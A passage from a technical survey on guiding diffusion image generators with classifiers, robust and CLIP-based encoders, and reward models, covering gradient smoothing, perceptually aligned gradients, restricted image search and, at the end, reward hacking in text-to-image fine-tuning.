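$$\hat\ell(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\, \ell(x + \sigma \epsilon) \,\big]$$

The loss $\ell$ may jump or oscillate arbitrarily fast, but $\hat\ell$ always has a gradient, because the derivative can act on the smooth normal density instead of on $\ell$:

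$$\nabla \hat\ell(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\, \epsilon\; \ell(x + \sigma\epsilon) \,\big]$$

In any direction $u$ of length one, the slope is then at most

$$\frac{C}{\sigma}\, \mathbb{E}\,|u \cdot \epsilon| = C \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi \sigma^2}}$$

since $u \cdot \epsilon$ is a standard normal number, whose average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8. A function with such a limit is called Lipschitz. Moving the image by a distance $r$ changes the averaged loss by at most $r$ times the limit.

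The negative log-probability has no upper limit, so the bound applies only to a capped version. A cap of $C = 10$ corresponds to a probability of about 0.005% for the requested class. With that cap, the slope of the averaged loss is at most about 16 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and about 798 at $\sigma = 0.01$. Moving the image by a distance of 0.01 can therefore change the averaged loss by at most 0.16 at $\sigma = 0.5$, but by up to 8 at $\sigma = 0.01$, which is most of its range. The protection from averaging weakens toward the end of sampling, as does the generator's own filtering of faint features.

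The bound comes from randomised smoothing, a defence against adversarial examples that averages a classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. Shen and colleagues adapted their proof from Salman and colleagues' 2019 work on this defence. For a probability, $C$ is 1. Suppose that at $\sigma = 0.5$ the averaged classifier gives "goldfinch" a probability of 0.9 and every other class at most 0.1. Each probability can change by at most 1.6 per unit of distance, so no perturbation with Euclidean length below 0.25 can change the answer.

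A noise-aware guide does not compute this average. It looks at one noisy image and returns one set of probabilities, and no step of the proof applies to its weights. The best possible noise-aware guide does have a bounded gradient, for a different reason. Applying Tweedie's formula to the images of class $y$, then to all images, and subtracting gives

$$\nabla_{x_t} \log p_t(y \mid x_t) = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{\sigma_t^2} \Big( \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t, y] - \mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t] \Big)$$

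This gradient points from the average of all the pictures $x_t$ could become towards the average of those in the class. Pixel values are bounded, so the difference between the two averages is too, although the factor multiplying it grows as the noise decreases. A real network only approximates this gradient, and Sahu and colleagues' construction shows that a network can approximate the probabilities closely but the gradient poorly.

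Averaging also leaves some misleading gradients unchanged. If the guide's score is linear, averaging it over Gaussian noise gives the same score. The guide with gradient $(1, 100)$, which was 100 times as sensitive to an invisible feature as to a visible one, would keep that gradient at any $\sigma$. Training on noisy images works better here because the noise hides the faint feature, so the classifier can no longer rely on it. For the two classes in that example, the best classifier of noisy images at $\alpha_t = 0.5$ has the gradient $(0.71, 0.014)$.

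### What off-the-shelf gradients look like

To compare the gradients themselves, Shen and colleagues used the classifiers without the generator. They started from a random background and took 1,000 gradient steps towards the class "cock" or "goldfinch". They gave the noise-aware classifier a noise level that fell from the maximum to zero over these steps.

The noise-aware classifier produced images that resembled the target birds, while an off-the-shelf ResNet-50 produced nothing recognisable. An adversarially trained classifier gave the most vivid images. Shen and colleagues showed only these two classes and judged the results by eye. The test also left out the generator, which would filter out some of the ResNet's invisible changes during real sampling.

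The failed "indigo bird" run included a generator. The run's loss fluctuated in the early steps and then fell quickly, much as Shen and colleagues' theory predicts, but the theory covers only the loss, not the picture. The low final loss is consistent with their explanation, adversarial gradients, but does not rule out other causes.

Measurements by Vaeth and colleagues support the part of the explanation about the guide. They compared their clean-trained female-face detector with a copy trained on noisy photographs. For each test photograph, they took two neighbouring noise levels, mixed in the same noise pattern at both, and divided the change in the classifier's gradient by the change in the image. The clean-trained network's gradient was far less stable. Giving it the estimate $\hat x_0$ instead of the noisy image made its gradient much more stable, though still less so than the noise-aware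 network's. Its accuracy on $\hat x_0$ was high, so accuracy again made the gradient look better than it was.

Lee and Lee attribute part of the problem to the generator. A model that predicts noise magnifies its own errors when it estimates the clean image, by a factor of 99 when the noisy image is 1% picture and 99% noise. Predicting the clean image directly avoids this magnification. Even a good guide's gradient is of little use if the guide is scoring a badly wrong estimate.

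They tested this on points along two crossing lines, embedded in spaces of up to 512 dimensions. One network predicted the noise, one the velocity and one the clean point. All three had the same design and were guided by the same classifier. In 512 dimensions, 93.3% of the guided samples stayed close to the lines when the network predicted clean points, compared with 21.5% for velocity and 0.5% for noise. Some of this gap may not come from guidance, because noise prediction works badly in high dimensions even without it. Lee and Lee cite an experiment on ImageNet pixels in which otherwise identical generators reached an FID of 372 when they predicted noise and 8.62 when they predicted clean images.

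Their comparison of large ImageNet generators is better evidence, since those models produce images of similar quality without a guide. At guidance strengths where a second classifier recognised the target bird species in about 26.6% of images from each model, the species-level FID was 32.9 for the model that predicts clean images and 38.1 for the one that predicts noise. The models also differ in size and in whether they work on pixels or compressed images, so the prediction target may not explain the whole difference.

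### Averaging the gradient

Shen and colleagues' remedy applies the idea behind smoothing to the guide's input. Averaging over Gaussian noise directly would take an impractically large number of noisy copies, because an image has so many dimensions. They instead apply a set $\mathcal{T}$ of random augmentations to the estimate $\hat x_0$, such as shifting it, resizing it, changing its colours or blanking out a patch, and average the gradients:

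$$g_t = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \nabla_{x_t}\, \ell\big( T(\hat x_0),\, y \big)$$

A gradient component that depends on exact pixel positions changes between augmented copies and tends to cancel, while one that follows an object's shape or colour adds up. With ten augmentations, the 1,000-step test on the ResNet-50 began to show the target's colour and shape. The ten augmentations raised the time per sampling step only from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds, because the guide is small compared with the generator.

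They support the method with a second smoothing bound, which holds for any noise with a smooth density. The bound covers only random values added to an image independently of its content. Shifts and crops are not noise of this kind, so the method has no guarantee like the one randomised smoothing gives.

To measure the gains, they added augmentation to FreeDoM, the earlier training-free method. They guided a face generator with segmentation maps (outlines of the regions of a face), sketches or texts, using 1,000 of each, and an ImageNet generator with text.

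| Test | FreeDoM | With Shen and colleagues' changes |
|---|---|---|
| Faces from segmentation maps, FID | 38.65 | 33.31 |
| Faces from sketches, FID | 52.18 | 41.26 |
| Faces from texts, FID | 46.13 | 41.25 |
| ImageNet from texts, CLIP score | 25.9 | 27.7 |

These gains come from two changes, because Shen and colleagues also switched to a Polyak step size, which divides the gradient by its squared length so that the step adapts to how steep the loss is. They show faces guided with the new step size alone, but they report scores without augmentation only for human motion, where the loss is a simple formula and not a neural network. There, the new step size cut the average squared distance from the target for the jogging prompt from 34.95 to 2.93. Since the step size alone can have such a large effect, we can't tell from the image results how much augmentation contributes.

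LGD-MC, another method in the same comparison, scores ten copies of $\hat x_0$ with Gaussian noise added. Its CLIP score was 24.3, below FreeDoM's, which fits the claim that ten noisy copies are too few. However, *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* reports that a 2024 method by Ye and colleagues, which also averages the guide over Gaussian noise, performs almost as well with fewer noise samples. The paper's explanation is that the randomness itself helps the sampler more than an accurate average does.

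*Efficient and Training-Free Single-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) still combines CLIP guidance with image augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes), and also varies the wording of the prompt ("a photo of", "an image of").

Vaeth and colleagues average over time instead. Their sampler keeps a running average of the guidance gradients:

$$v_t = 0.99\, v_{t+1} + 0.01\, g_t$$

where step $t+1$ comes just before step $t$ in sampling. Each new gradient gets a weight of 1%, so a component that flips sign from step to step nearly vanishes. The average starts at zero, which also keeps guidance weak in the first steps, when the estimates are least reliable.

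Without stabilisation, the clean-trained guide pushed samples so far off course that the generator could not recover. With $\hat x_0$ and the running average, the guided samples had an FID of 13.9 against real photographs of the target class, better than with the noise-aware guide. On synthetic pictures of sports balls, the share that the classifier labelled as baseballs rose from 29.63% without guidance to 91.05% with guidance, and the FID against real baseball images fell from 155.19 to 18.52. The same classifier guided and labelled the images, so the FID is the more trustworthy result.

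Both kinds of averaging work best against irregularities specific to one network. They should help less against non-robust features, which point the same way at every step and often survive a change of crop. In Crawford and colleagues' experiment, ordinary adversarial examples nearly always kept their false label after random crops, flips and colour changes, which suggests the same limit.

### Calibration and the case for off-the-shelf guides

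In 2023, Ma and colleagues found that off-the-shelf classifiers can be better guides than noise-aware ones. They judged classifiers by calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. If a classifier is 90% confident on a group of images but classifies 60% of them correctly, its calibration error on that group is 0.3. They measured this error on the 128-by-128-pixel images produced during sampling and averaged it over the sampling steps.

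| Guide | Calibration error | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-aware classifier | 0.51 | 8.27 |
| Off-the-shelf ResNet, given $\hat x_0$ | 0.35 | 7.17 |
| ResNet first, noise-aware classifier for the last 50 of 250 steps | 0.28 | 6.94 |

The noise-aware classifier was better calibrated than the ResNet only in the last 50 sampling steps. At higher noise levels it was worse, perhaps because heavily noised training images contain too little information to learn from. This is evidence against the assumption that training on noise makes a guide better at every stage of sampling.

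Calibration concerns a classifier's outputs, however, so good calibration alone doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient. Ma and colleagues' theorem links calibration to gradient accuracy only for smooth classifiers, and Sahu and colleagues object that it also excludes regions where images are very improbable. The calibration measurements are also rough. Ma and colleagues report errors of 0.28, 0.34 and 0.35 for the same ResNet in different comparisons, a spread as large as the gap between the last two rows of the table.

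They smoothed the ResNet by replacing its activation function, which has a kink at zero, with a rounded version called Softplus, while keeping the trained weights. In their tests, this lowered the calibration error from 0.34 to 0.07 and FID from 7.17 to 6.61. With all their changes, including the unequal temperatures and stronger guidance in the middle of sampling, an off-the-shelf ResNet-101 reached an FID of 2.19 over 50,000 images, compared with 2.97 for the noise-aware classifier, 2.43 for classifier-free guidance, and 5.91 for the generator without a guide.

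These results are compatible with Shen and colleagues' failures, because the guides had different roles. Ma and colleagues' generator already received the class label, so the ResNet only had to sharpen pictures of the right class. In Shen and colleagues' text-guided ImageNet tests, the generator received no label or text, so all the information about the prompt had to come from the guide's gradient. FID may also overstate how much the ResNet improves the images, because some changes that raise the ResNet's score may transfer to Inception, the network used to compute FID, which was trained on the same photographs.

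## Robust guides and restricted image search

Averaging a guide's gradient does little against non-robust features. Some researchers instead retrain the guide so that it stops relying on these features, and others keep the guide unchanged and restrict the images that the search can reach.

### Perceptually aligned gradients

Interest in retraining the guide grew out of a side effect of adversarial training. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, displayed the input gradients of the loss as images for ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers. The ordinary classifiers' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained classifiers followed edges and other visible parts of the object. Researchers now call an input gradient perceptually aligned when it looks to people like features of the target class.

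Tsipras and colleagues then attacked ordinary and robust classifiers by projected gradient descent, with a much larger budget than they had used in training. The attacks on ordinary classifiers produced noisy versions of the original photographs, while those on robust classifiers often produced images that looked like another class. A large enough attack on a robust classifier therefore does roughly what a guide should do, which is to make an image look like a given class.

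They explain this by noting that the attacks used in adversarial training make changes people barely notice, so a classifier that withstands them must ignore those changes too. They illustrate the trade-off with artificial data whose label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One feature equals the label 95% of the time. Many other features are each faintly related to it, with a mean of $\eta y$ and a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 faint features and $\eta = 0.03$, a classifier that averages them is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may shift each feature by 0.06 can reverse the sign of the mean of every faint feature, which cuts the accuracy to 0.1%.

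For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the effect of training on attacked data can be worked out directly. The margin $y\, w \cdot x$ is positive when the classifier is right, and the worst shift within a budget of $\epsilon$ lowers it by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The average margin under attack is then

$$\sum_i \big( w_i\, \mathbb{E}[\,y\, x_i\,] - \epsilon\, |w_i| \big)$$

Each unit of positive weight on a faint feature adds $0.03 - 0.06 = -0.03$, while a unit on the strong feature adds $0.90 - 0.06 = 0.84$. Adversarial training therefore moves the weight to the strong feature, which lowers accuracy on clean data. The gradient moves there too, because the gradient of a linear score is its weights. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on such data has at most 19% accuracy under this attack.

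Other ways of making a classifier robust also produce aligned gradients as a side effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them in classifiers defended by randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of the input.

Making a classifier more robust can eventually reduce alignment. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compares the input gradients of CIFAR-10 classifiers with independent estimates of the score, the gradient of the log-density that diffusion models learn. Under three kinds of robust training, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. On small ImageNet images, excessively robust classifiers lost both accuracy and alignment. The paper attributes alignment to resisting changes that take an image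 away from the region where real images lie. On that account, a classifier that also resists changes within the region starts to ignore real differences between images.

### Pictures from a single classifier

If following a robust classifier's gradient adds recognisable features to an image, it might produce pictures without a generator. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tried this with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019). For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the training photographs and sampled a starting image from it. They then ran projected gradient descent to lower the loss for that class, keeping the image within a fixed distance of its start.

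The results were recognisable and varied, even though the classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet. Their Inception Score was 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, the strongest ImageNet generator at the time, but their FID was much worse, 36.0 against 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attributed the high Inception Score to their samples being "essentially adversarial examples", which transfer to the Inception network and make its predictions confident. This bears on Ho and Salimans' worry that classifier guidance may do well on quality measures by fooling them. Aligned gradients make the pictures look better to people but can still inflate a score that another classifier computes.

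A robust classifier can still rely on the wrong features. Santurkar and colleagues trained classifiers to tell horses from zebras and used the classifiers' gradients to turn one animal into the other. With one robust classifier, this changed the background instead of the animal, which was what the user wanted to change. The classifier could rely on the background because small perturbations cannot erase it.

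### Do aligned gradients make a classifier robust?

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested whether the link also runs in the other direction. They had to produce aligned gradients without showing the classifier any attacked images, since otherwise the attacks themselves could explain the robustness. They added a term to the usual loss that turns the gradient of every logit towards a target direction $g(x, c)$:

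$$-\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_c \Big( 1 - \cos\big( \nabla_x S_c(x),\; g(x, c) \big) \Big)$$

The simplest targets point from the image $x$ towards a representative of class $c$, such as the average of the class's training photographs or the one nearest to $x$. Another kind of target comes from a diffusion model.

Classifiers trained this way were about as robust as adversarially trained ones. They did better when data were scarce and with vision transformers (networks that process an image as a grid of patches) trained from scratch. Adding the new term to existing adversarial training methods improved robustness by up to 2.24% against attacks of the kind used in training and up to 5.25% against other attacks.

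These results are good evidence that one way of aligning gradients makes classifiers more robust. They do not establish that every classifier with aligned gradients is robust, partly because alignment has no agreed measure. Ganz and colleagues judged it by eye and note that countless gradients would count as aligned. Training towards some of their targets is also close to training for robustness directly. For example, the two classes from earlier have averages that differ by 1 in a visible feature and by 0.01 in an invisible one, and the most accurate classifier for them has the gradient $(1, 100)$. A target based on class averages points along $(1, 0.01)$ on average, so training towards it removes nearly all the weight on the invisible feature, which an attacker could exploit.

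### A robust guide for a diffusion model

In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), Kawar, Ganz and Elad used a robust classifier to guide diffusion sampling. They trained it from scratch because existing robust classifiers had not been trained on the noisy images that occur during sampling. It had the same design as Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-aware guide.

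1. Take a labelled ImageNet photograph at 128 by 128 pixels and mix in noise at a randomly chosen level.
2. Attack the noisy image with up to seven steps of projected gradient descent, keeping the Euclidean length of the change at or below 0.5.
3. Stop the attack as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image.

An untrained classifier already gets most images wrong, so stopping the attack early means it trains mostly on unattacked images at first and on more strongly attacked ones as it improves.

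They guided a generator that also receives the class label, and generated 50,000 images for each measurement. The ordinary guide is Dhariwal and Nichol's.

| Guide | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust | 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

The ordinary guide improves FID by 2.94, and making it robust improves it by only another 0.12. Ma and colleagues later got a larger gain on the same benchmark, reaching an FID of 2.19 with an off-the-shelf classifier and no adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Kawar and colleagues measured an FID of 7.67 without guidance, 7.62 with the best ordinary guide and 7.58 with the best robust one. The robust guide did better at every guidance scale they tried, but by at most 0.08.

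The loss of recall comes from the choice of scale. Kawar and colleagues used the scale that gave each guide its best FID, and the robust guide's was twice as high. At the same scale, the robust guide has the advantage on both measures:

| Guidance scale | Ordinary: precision | Ordinary: recall | Robust: precision | Robust: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
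| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

At a scale of 0.5, the two guides are within 0.01 of each other. Robust training therefore lets a sampler use stronger guidance with less loss of variety, though the benefit is modest.

Because an image can fool FID too, Kawar and colleagues also ran a survey. For each of 200 classes, they generated one image with each guide from the same random seed, then asked people which image was more realistic and closer to the description. Each pair received about 25 answers. Among people who chose a side, the majority preferred the robust guide's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary guide's in 31.5%, with the rest tied.

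Counting pairs overstates the preference for the robust guide. In the 5,018 individual answers, raters favoured the robust guide 40.4% of the time, favoured the ordinary one 32.4% of the time and otherwise saw no difference. The survey also used a different guidance scale for each guide. Stronger guidance usually makes single images more typical of their class but reduces variety, and raters who see one pair at a time cannot notice that reduction. Some of the preference may therefore be for stronger guidance.

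The gain may be small partly because training on noisy images already provides much of the robustness. The noise in $x_t$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma_t$ along any single direction. While $\sigma_t$ is above 0.5, an attack of length 0.5 moves the image by less than one standard deviation of the noise, and a noise-aware classifier has already learned to tolerate shifts of that size. Robust training should matter most later in sampling, once $\alpha_t$ rises above 0.75.

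Kawar and colleagues also argue that adversarial training closes the loophole that Srinivas and Fleuret found, in which a classifier's gradients change while its loss does not. They reason that the attack follows the gradient, so any change to the gradient must change the loss. This fails for their own example, a function added to every logit, because the function cancels out of the gradient that the attack follows and leaves both the attack and the loss unchanged. A high-frequency ripple of height $a$ can also survive adversarial training, because it changes the worst loss within the budget by at most $a$. Adversarial training does penalise large changes in the output from small changes in the image, which is how non-robust features cause harm.

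### Robust versions of CLIP

The public CLIP models can benefit more from this treatment than a noise-aware classifier can, since they were never trained on noisy images. In *CLIPAG*, Ganz and Elad (2023) displayed the input gradients of an ordinary CLIP model for various texts. The gradients had no visible relation to the text and showed a blocky pattern from the patches into which the network divides an image. Randomised smoothing helped somewhat, and adversarial training helped most.

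They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder and kept its text encoder fixed. For each batch, an attack altered each image to lower its similarity to its caption, and the training step raised the similarity again. The attack's Euclidean budget was 1.5, or about one brightness step per colour value if spread evenly. They kept the budget this small because they wanted aligned gradients rather than strong robustness, and stronger attacks might have damaged what CLIP had learned.

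Ganz and Elad tested the new encoder in CLIPDraw, a program that adjusts a set of curves until CLIP gives the drawing a high similarity score with a text. CLIPDraw normally averages this score over many randomly altered copies of the drawing. They made drawings for 100 prompts with and without this augmentation, then tested whether a separate, larger CLIP model could match each drawing to its prompt among the 100.

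| | Ordinary CLIP | CLIPAG |
|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 1% | 32% |
| With augmentation | 70% | 72% |

Without augmentation, the other model did no better than chance (1%) at matching ordinary CLIP's drawings to their prompts. With augmentation, CLIP and CLIPAG scored nearly the same on this test, although CLIPAG still led by 52% to 31% with a second judge. Robust training and augmentation seem to fix much of the same problem.

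CLIPAG could also make pictures without a generator, by changing the pixels of a blurry starting image over 1,000 steps with augmentation. On captions from MS-COCO, this gave an FID of 42.3, compared with 12.2 for GLIDE in 2021. The pictures tended to look like cartoons, and some contained words from the caption. *CLIPAG* reports that, for a prompt about a fiesta, the optimisation pushed the image towards spelling out "fiesta". Writing the word raises the image's similarity to the caption without drawing the scene, so visible changes can still mislead a robust encoder that resists many invisible ones.

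*Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (Ganz and Elad, 2024) aims to make the generated images realistic. Its model, CLIP-JEM, treats CLIP's similarity score as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability, so that well-matched pairs of image and text count as probable. The method still uses adversarial training, but it also trains the encoder on images made with the encoder's own gradients. Each image starts as random noise and is changed over 50 gradient steps to raise its similarity to a caption. The encoder is then trained to score that image below the real photograph for the same caption.

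They compared it with a CLIPAG model that had the same network design and training settings, on 30,000 images for MS-COCO captions.

| Encoder | Augmentation | FID | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG, 200 million parameters | yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIPAG, 200 million parameters | no | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIP-JEM, 200 million parameters | no | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| CLIP-JEM, 846 million parameters | no | 23.4 | 33.5 |
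| CLIP-JEM, vision transformer, 88 million parameters | no | 68.3 | 34.5 |

At equal size, CLIP-JEM without augmentation has a much better FID than CLIPAG with augmentation, but CLIPAG has the higher CLIP similarity. The highest similarity belongs to the CLIP-JEM vision transformer, which has the worst FID of the three CLIP-JEM models. The model used to compute the similarity was a vision transformer of the same design, so some of that high score may come from transfer.

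In short training runs that used only one of the two losses, the counterexamples produced no meaningful pictures, while adversarial training produced meaningful but unrealistic ones. The counterexamples therefore seem to refine gradients that adversarial training has already aligned. CLIP-JEM's pictures also lack variety, and repeated runs on the same prompt produce similar ones.

An encoder that is harder to fool should also be better at measuring how well an image matches a text. Ganz and Elad scored three kinds of image against an editing instruction: edits by a strong image editor, the unedited originals and pure noise. They then attacked the images with a perturbation budget of 2/255, lowering the scores of the edits and raising those of the originals and the noise.

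| Images | CLIP, before | CLIP, after attack | CLIP-JEM, before | CLIP-JEM, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Unedited | 0.274 | 0.355 | 0.181 | 0.187 |
| Noise | 0.203 | 0.304 | 0.091 | 0.096 |

After the attack, ordinary CLIP scored noise well above the edited pictures, while CLIP-JEM still ranked all three kinds of image correctly. There is less evidence that CLIP-JEM works as a guide. Ganz and Elad used it to steer ImageNet diffusion models towards texts in 25 sampling steps, but they show only example pictures.

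### Restricting the search

The other remedy keeps the ordinary guide and changes what the search adjusts. VQGAN-CLIP, which Crowson and colleagues published in 2022, adjusts the internal code of a VQGAN, a pretrained network that turns a grid of codes into a picture. Every result is therefore something that the network can draw. This restriction was too weak by itself. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) reports that early users quickly found that augmentations improved and stabilised the results. When Ganz and Elad removed the augmentations, ordinary CLIP produced meaningless pictures even though they still came from the VQGAN. CLIPDraw's 1% result without augmentation shows that restricting pictures to curves is also too weak by itself.

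Fort and Whitaker's method, Direct Ascent Synthesis, needs no generator. It describes a picture as a sum of layers at every size from a single pixel to full resolution. The layer $P_r$ has $r$ by $r$ pixels in three colours, and the program enlarges each layer to 224 by 224 pixels before adding them up:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \tanh\Big( \sum_{r} \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r) \Big)$$

The function tanh keeps every colour value between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the layers at once to maximise the total similarity between the picture and a text $c$,

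$$\sum_i \sum_j \cos\big( f_i(T_j(I)),\; g_i(c) \big)$$

where $i$ runs over three CLIP models and $j$ over 32 altered copies of the picture. Each copy $T_j(I)$ has a random shift of up to 56 pixels and some added noise. After 100 gradient steps, which take seconds on one graphics processor, the result is a recognisable picture of, for example, a volcanic eruption in Iceland.

Fort and Whitaker compare three pictures to show what each part contributes. Adjusting the pixels directly gives a typical adversarial pattern. Adding the altered copies and the extra CLIP models gives some structure but no coherent picture, and adding the layers as well gives a natural-looking picture. They report that the layers also fail without the shifts and noise. The only evidence for the comparison is these pictures, with no FID or human ratings.

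The layers do not rule any picture out. The finest layer has one value for every colour value in the image, so it could hold any adversarial pattern by itself. The layers change how far a gradient step moves each kind of pattern. Let $g$ be the gradient with respect to the pixels, before the tanh, and let the matrix $R_r$ stand for enlarging layer $r$. By the chain rule, a step of size $\eta$ on the layers moves the picture by

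$$\eta \sum_r R_r R_r^{\top} g$$

instead of $\eta\, g$. A pixel in layer $r$ gathers the gradient from about $(224/r)^2$ pixels of the picture and then moves all of them together. A pattern that repeats $f$ times across the picture needs a layer at least $2f$ pixels wide. If there is a layer of every size from 1 to 224, the step therefore magnifies that pattern by roughly

$$\sum_{r = 2f}^{224} \Big( \frac{224}{r} \Big)^2 \approx 224^2 \Big( \frac{1}{2f} - \frac{1}{224} \Big)$$

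A broad pattern that repeats twice across the image grows about 55 times as fast as a fine one that repeats 56 times, whereas with direct pixel steps both would grow at the same rate. Adversarial patterns that depend on fine detail therefore grow more slowly, and a 100-step search ends before they can become as strong as the broad ones.

Fort and Whitaker support their method with the power spectrum, which measures how much of a picture's variation lies at each frequency $f$. Power in their pictures falls roughly as $1/f^2$, as it does in natural photographs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the slope may come largely from the layers, regardless of CLIP's contribution. For most frequencies the magnification above is proportional to $1/f$, and power is the square of amplitude, so the layers would turn a gradient with equal strength at every frequency into a picture with a $1/f^2$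 spectrum. Filtered random noise can have the same spectrum and look like clouds.

A diffusion generator also changes the gradient. For normally distributed data, exact guidance moves the image by $w \Sigma g$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data, so the image changes most along patterns that vary a lot in real images. The layers are a crude substitute for $\Sigma$ that depends only on frequency. A trained generator has also learned which shapes and textures occur together.

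### One CLIP model, noise or a picture

With the same weights, CLIP can guide a search to noise or to an image of a volcano. It can score both highly, and the way the search represents the image determines which kind it reaches first. A misleading result therefore depends on both the guide and the search. This also explains why the same off-the-shelf model can fail when its gradient changes pixels directly but work when the gradient passes through a good generator.

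Fort and Whitaker conclude that models trained only to match or classify images contain much of the knowledge needed to generate them. The argument has some force, because the layers contain no information about volcanoes, so the recognisable content must come from CLIP. Fort and Whitaker also rebuilt pictures from CLIP's 512-number summary of an image and recovered the main objects, layout and style. But they found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at generating pictures, for no obvious reason, and they have no full theory of why the layers work.

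CLIP can guide a search to good pictures and still score poor ones highly. In Ganz and Elad's CLIPDraw test without augmentation, ordinary CLIP gave high probabilities for the requested text to the poor drawings it had guided. Fort and Whitaker's search, like CLIPAG, tends to write the caption into the picture. They suppress this by giving the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight in the objective.

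Reznik and colleagues combined both remedies in their experiment, in which people and robust classifiers disagreed about generated pictures. They searched only pictures that BigGAN can generate, each described by 130 numbers, and targeted adversarially trained classifiers. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the numbers without using gradients, so irregular gradients cannot explain the outcome. Earlier searches, which changed the pixels of smaller images directly, had often produced unrecognisable pictures when they sought images on which two robust classifiers disagreed. In this experiment, every picture contained something like an object, and people mostly agreed on what it was.

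The classifiers' answers were still no better than chance on the pictures made to target them. Even where all ten raters of a picture agreed, each classifier matched them 45.3–54.5% of the time. In a simulation where people's answers followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier agreed with the simulated answers at least 85.5% of the time, so the design of the pictures did not force this result. Among 17 other robust classifiers, the more robust ones did not agree with people significantly more often. Restricting the search replaced unrecognisable pictures with clear ones that the classifier mislabelled, and a generator guided by such a classifier could draw a convincing picture of the wrong thing.

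## Reward models as guides and reward hacking

Developers train a reward model on people's choices between images, so its score should track human judgement more closely than a classifier's probability does. But optimising images against the score can keep raising it while people see no improvement, or see the images get worse. Researchers call this reward hacking and disagree about its cause.

Three reward models recur in the experiments. HPSv2 and PickScore are CLIP models fine-tuned on human preferences, while ImageReward adapts BLIP, another pretrained image-text model (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*).

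### Steering and fine-tuning

A reward model's gradient can change either the image or the generator's weights. Steering, the reward guidance already described, changes only the image, so every new image needs its own gradient computations.

Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights $\theta$ so that it produces high-scoring images without further help. If $x_0$ is the picture that the generator makes from starting noise $x_T$ and prompt $c$, training looks for the weights that maximise the average of $r(x_0, c)$ over many prompts and noise images. By the chain rule, the gradient for one picture is

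$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0, c) = \Big( \frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta} \Big)^{\top} \nabla_{x_0}\, r(x_0, c)$$

The factor on the right is the reward model's input gradient, and the factor on the left turns it into a change to the weights.

The full gradient calculation would run backwards through every sampling step (50 for the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5) and keep all the intermediate results in memory. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) describes several shortcuts. DRaFT follows the gradient through only the last few steps, often just one. AlignProp does the same but picks the number of steps at random for each update. ReFL samples normally up to a random point in the last quarter of the process, jumps from there to an estimate of the clean image, and follows the gradient through that single prediction. DRTune makes a similar jump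 but also follows the gradient through a tenth of the earlier steps.

The generator filters a guide's gradient least at the last sampling step, so invisible changes to the image pass through most easily when DRaFT trains only that step.

Steering and fine-tuning also differ in what restrains them. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that the density $p(x)\,e^{w\, r(x)}$, at which steering aims, is the distribution $q$ that maximises

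$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[ r(x) \big] - \frac{1}{w}\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\Vert\, p)$$

The second term penalizes moving away from the original generator's distribution $p$. Fine-tuning on the reward alone omits this term, as if $w$ were infinite. At its optimum, the generator always returns the highest-scoring image for each prompt, however improbable that image was before training. Developers prevent this by stopping early, training only a small set of added weights, or restoring the KL penalty.

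### Hacking without an attacker

Unlike adversarial examples in the usual sense, reward hacking and guidance in general do not require an original image, a limit on how much it can be changed, or somebody who wants the model to fail. The flaws that reward hacking produces can also be visible, and oversaturated colours are a common one.

Reward hacking can happen even when the reward model is correct, if what it measures is too narrow. For example, GenEval automatically checks whether a picture contains the objects and arrangement that the prompt asks for. It doesn't measure backgrounds, so a picture of the right objects on an empty background can deserve full marks. This differs from an adversarial example, which always involves a wrong answer.

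Hong and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that makes the true objective worse. By that definition, establishing reward hacking requires some measure of the true objective. For images this means human judgement, which is expensive, and most studies use a second reward model instead.

### The case for an adversarial attack

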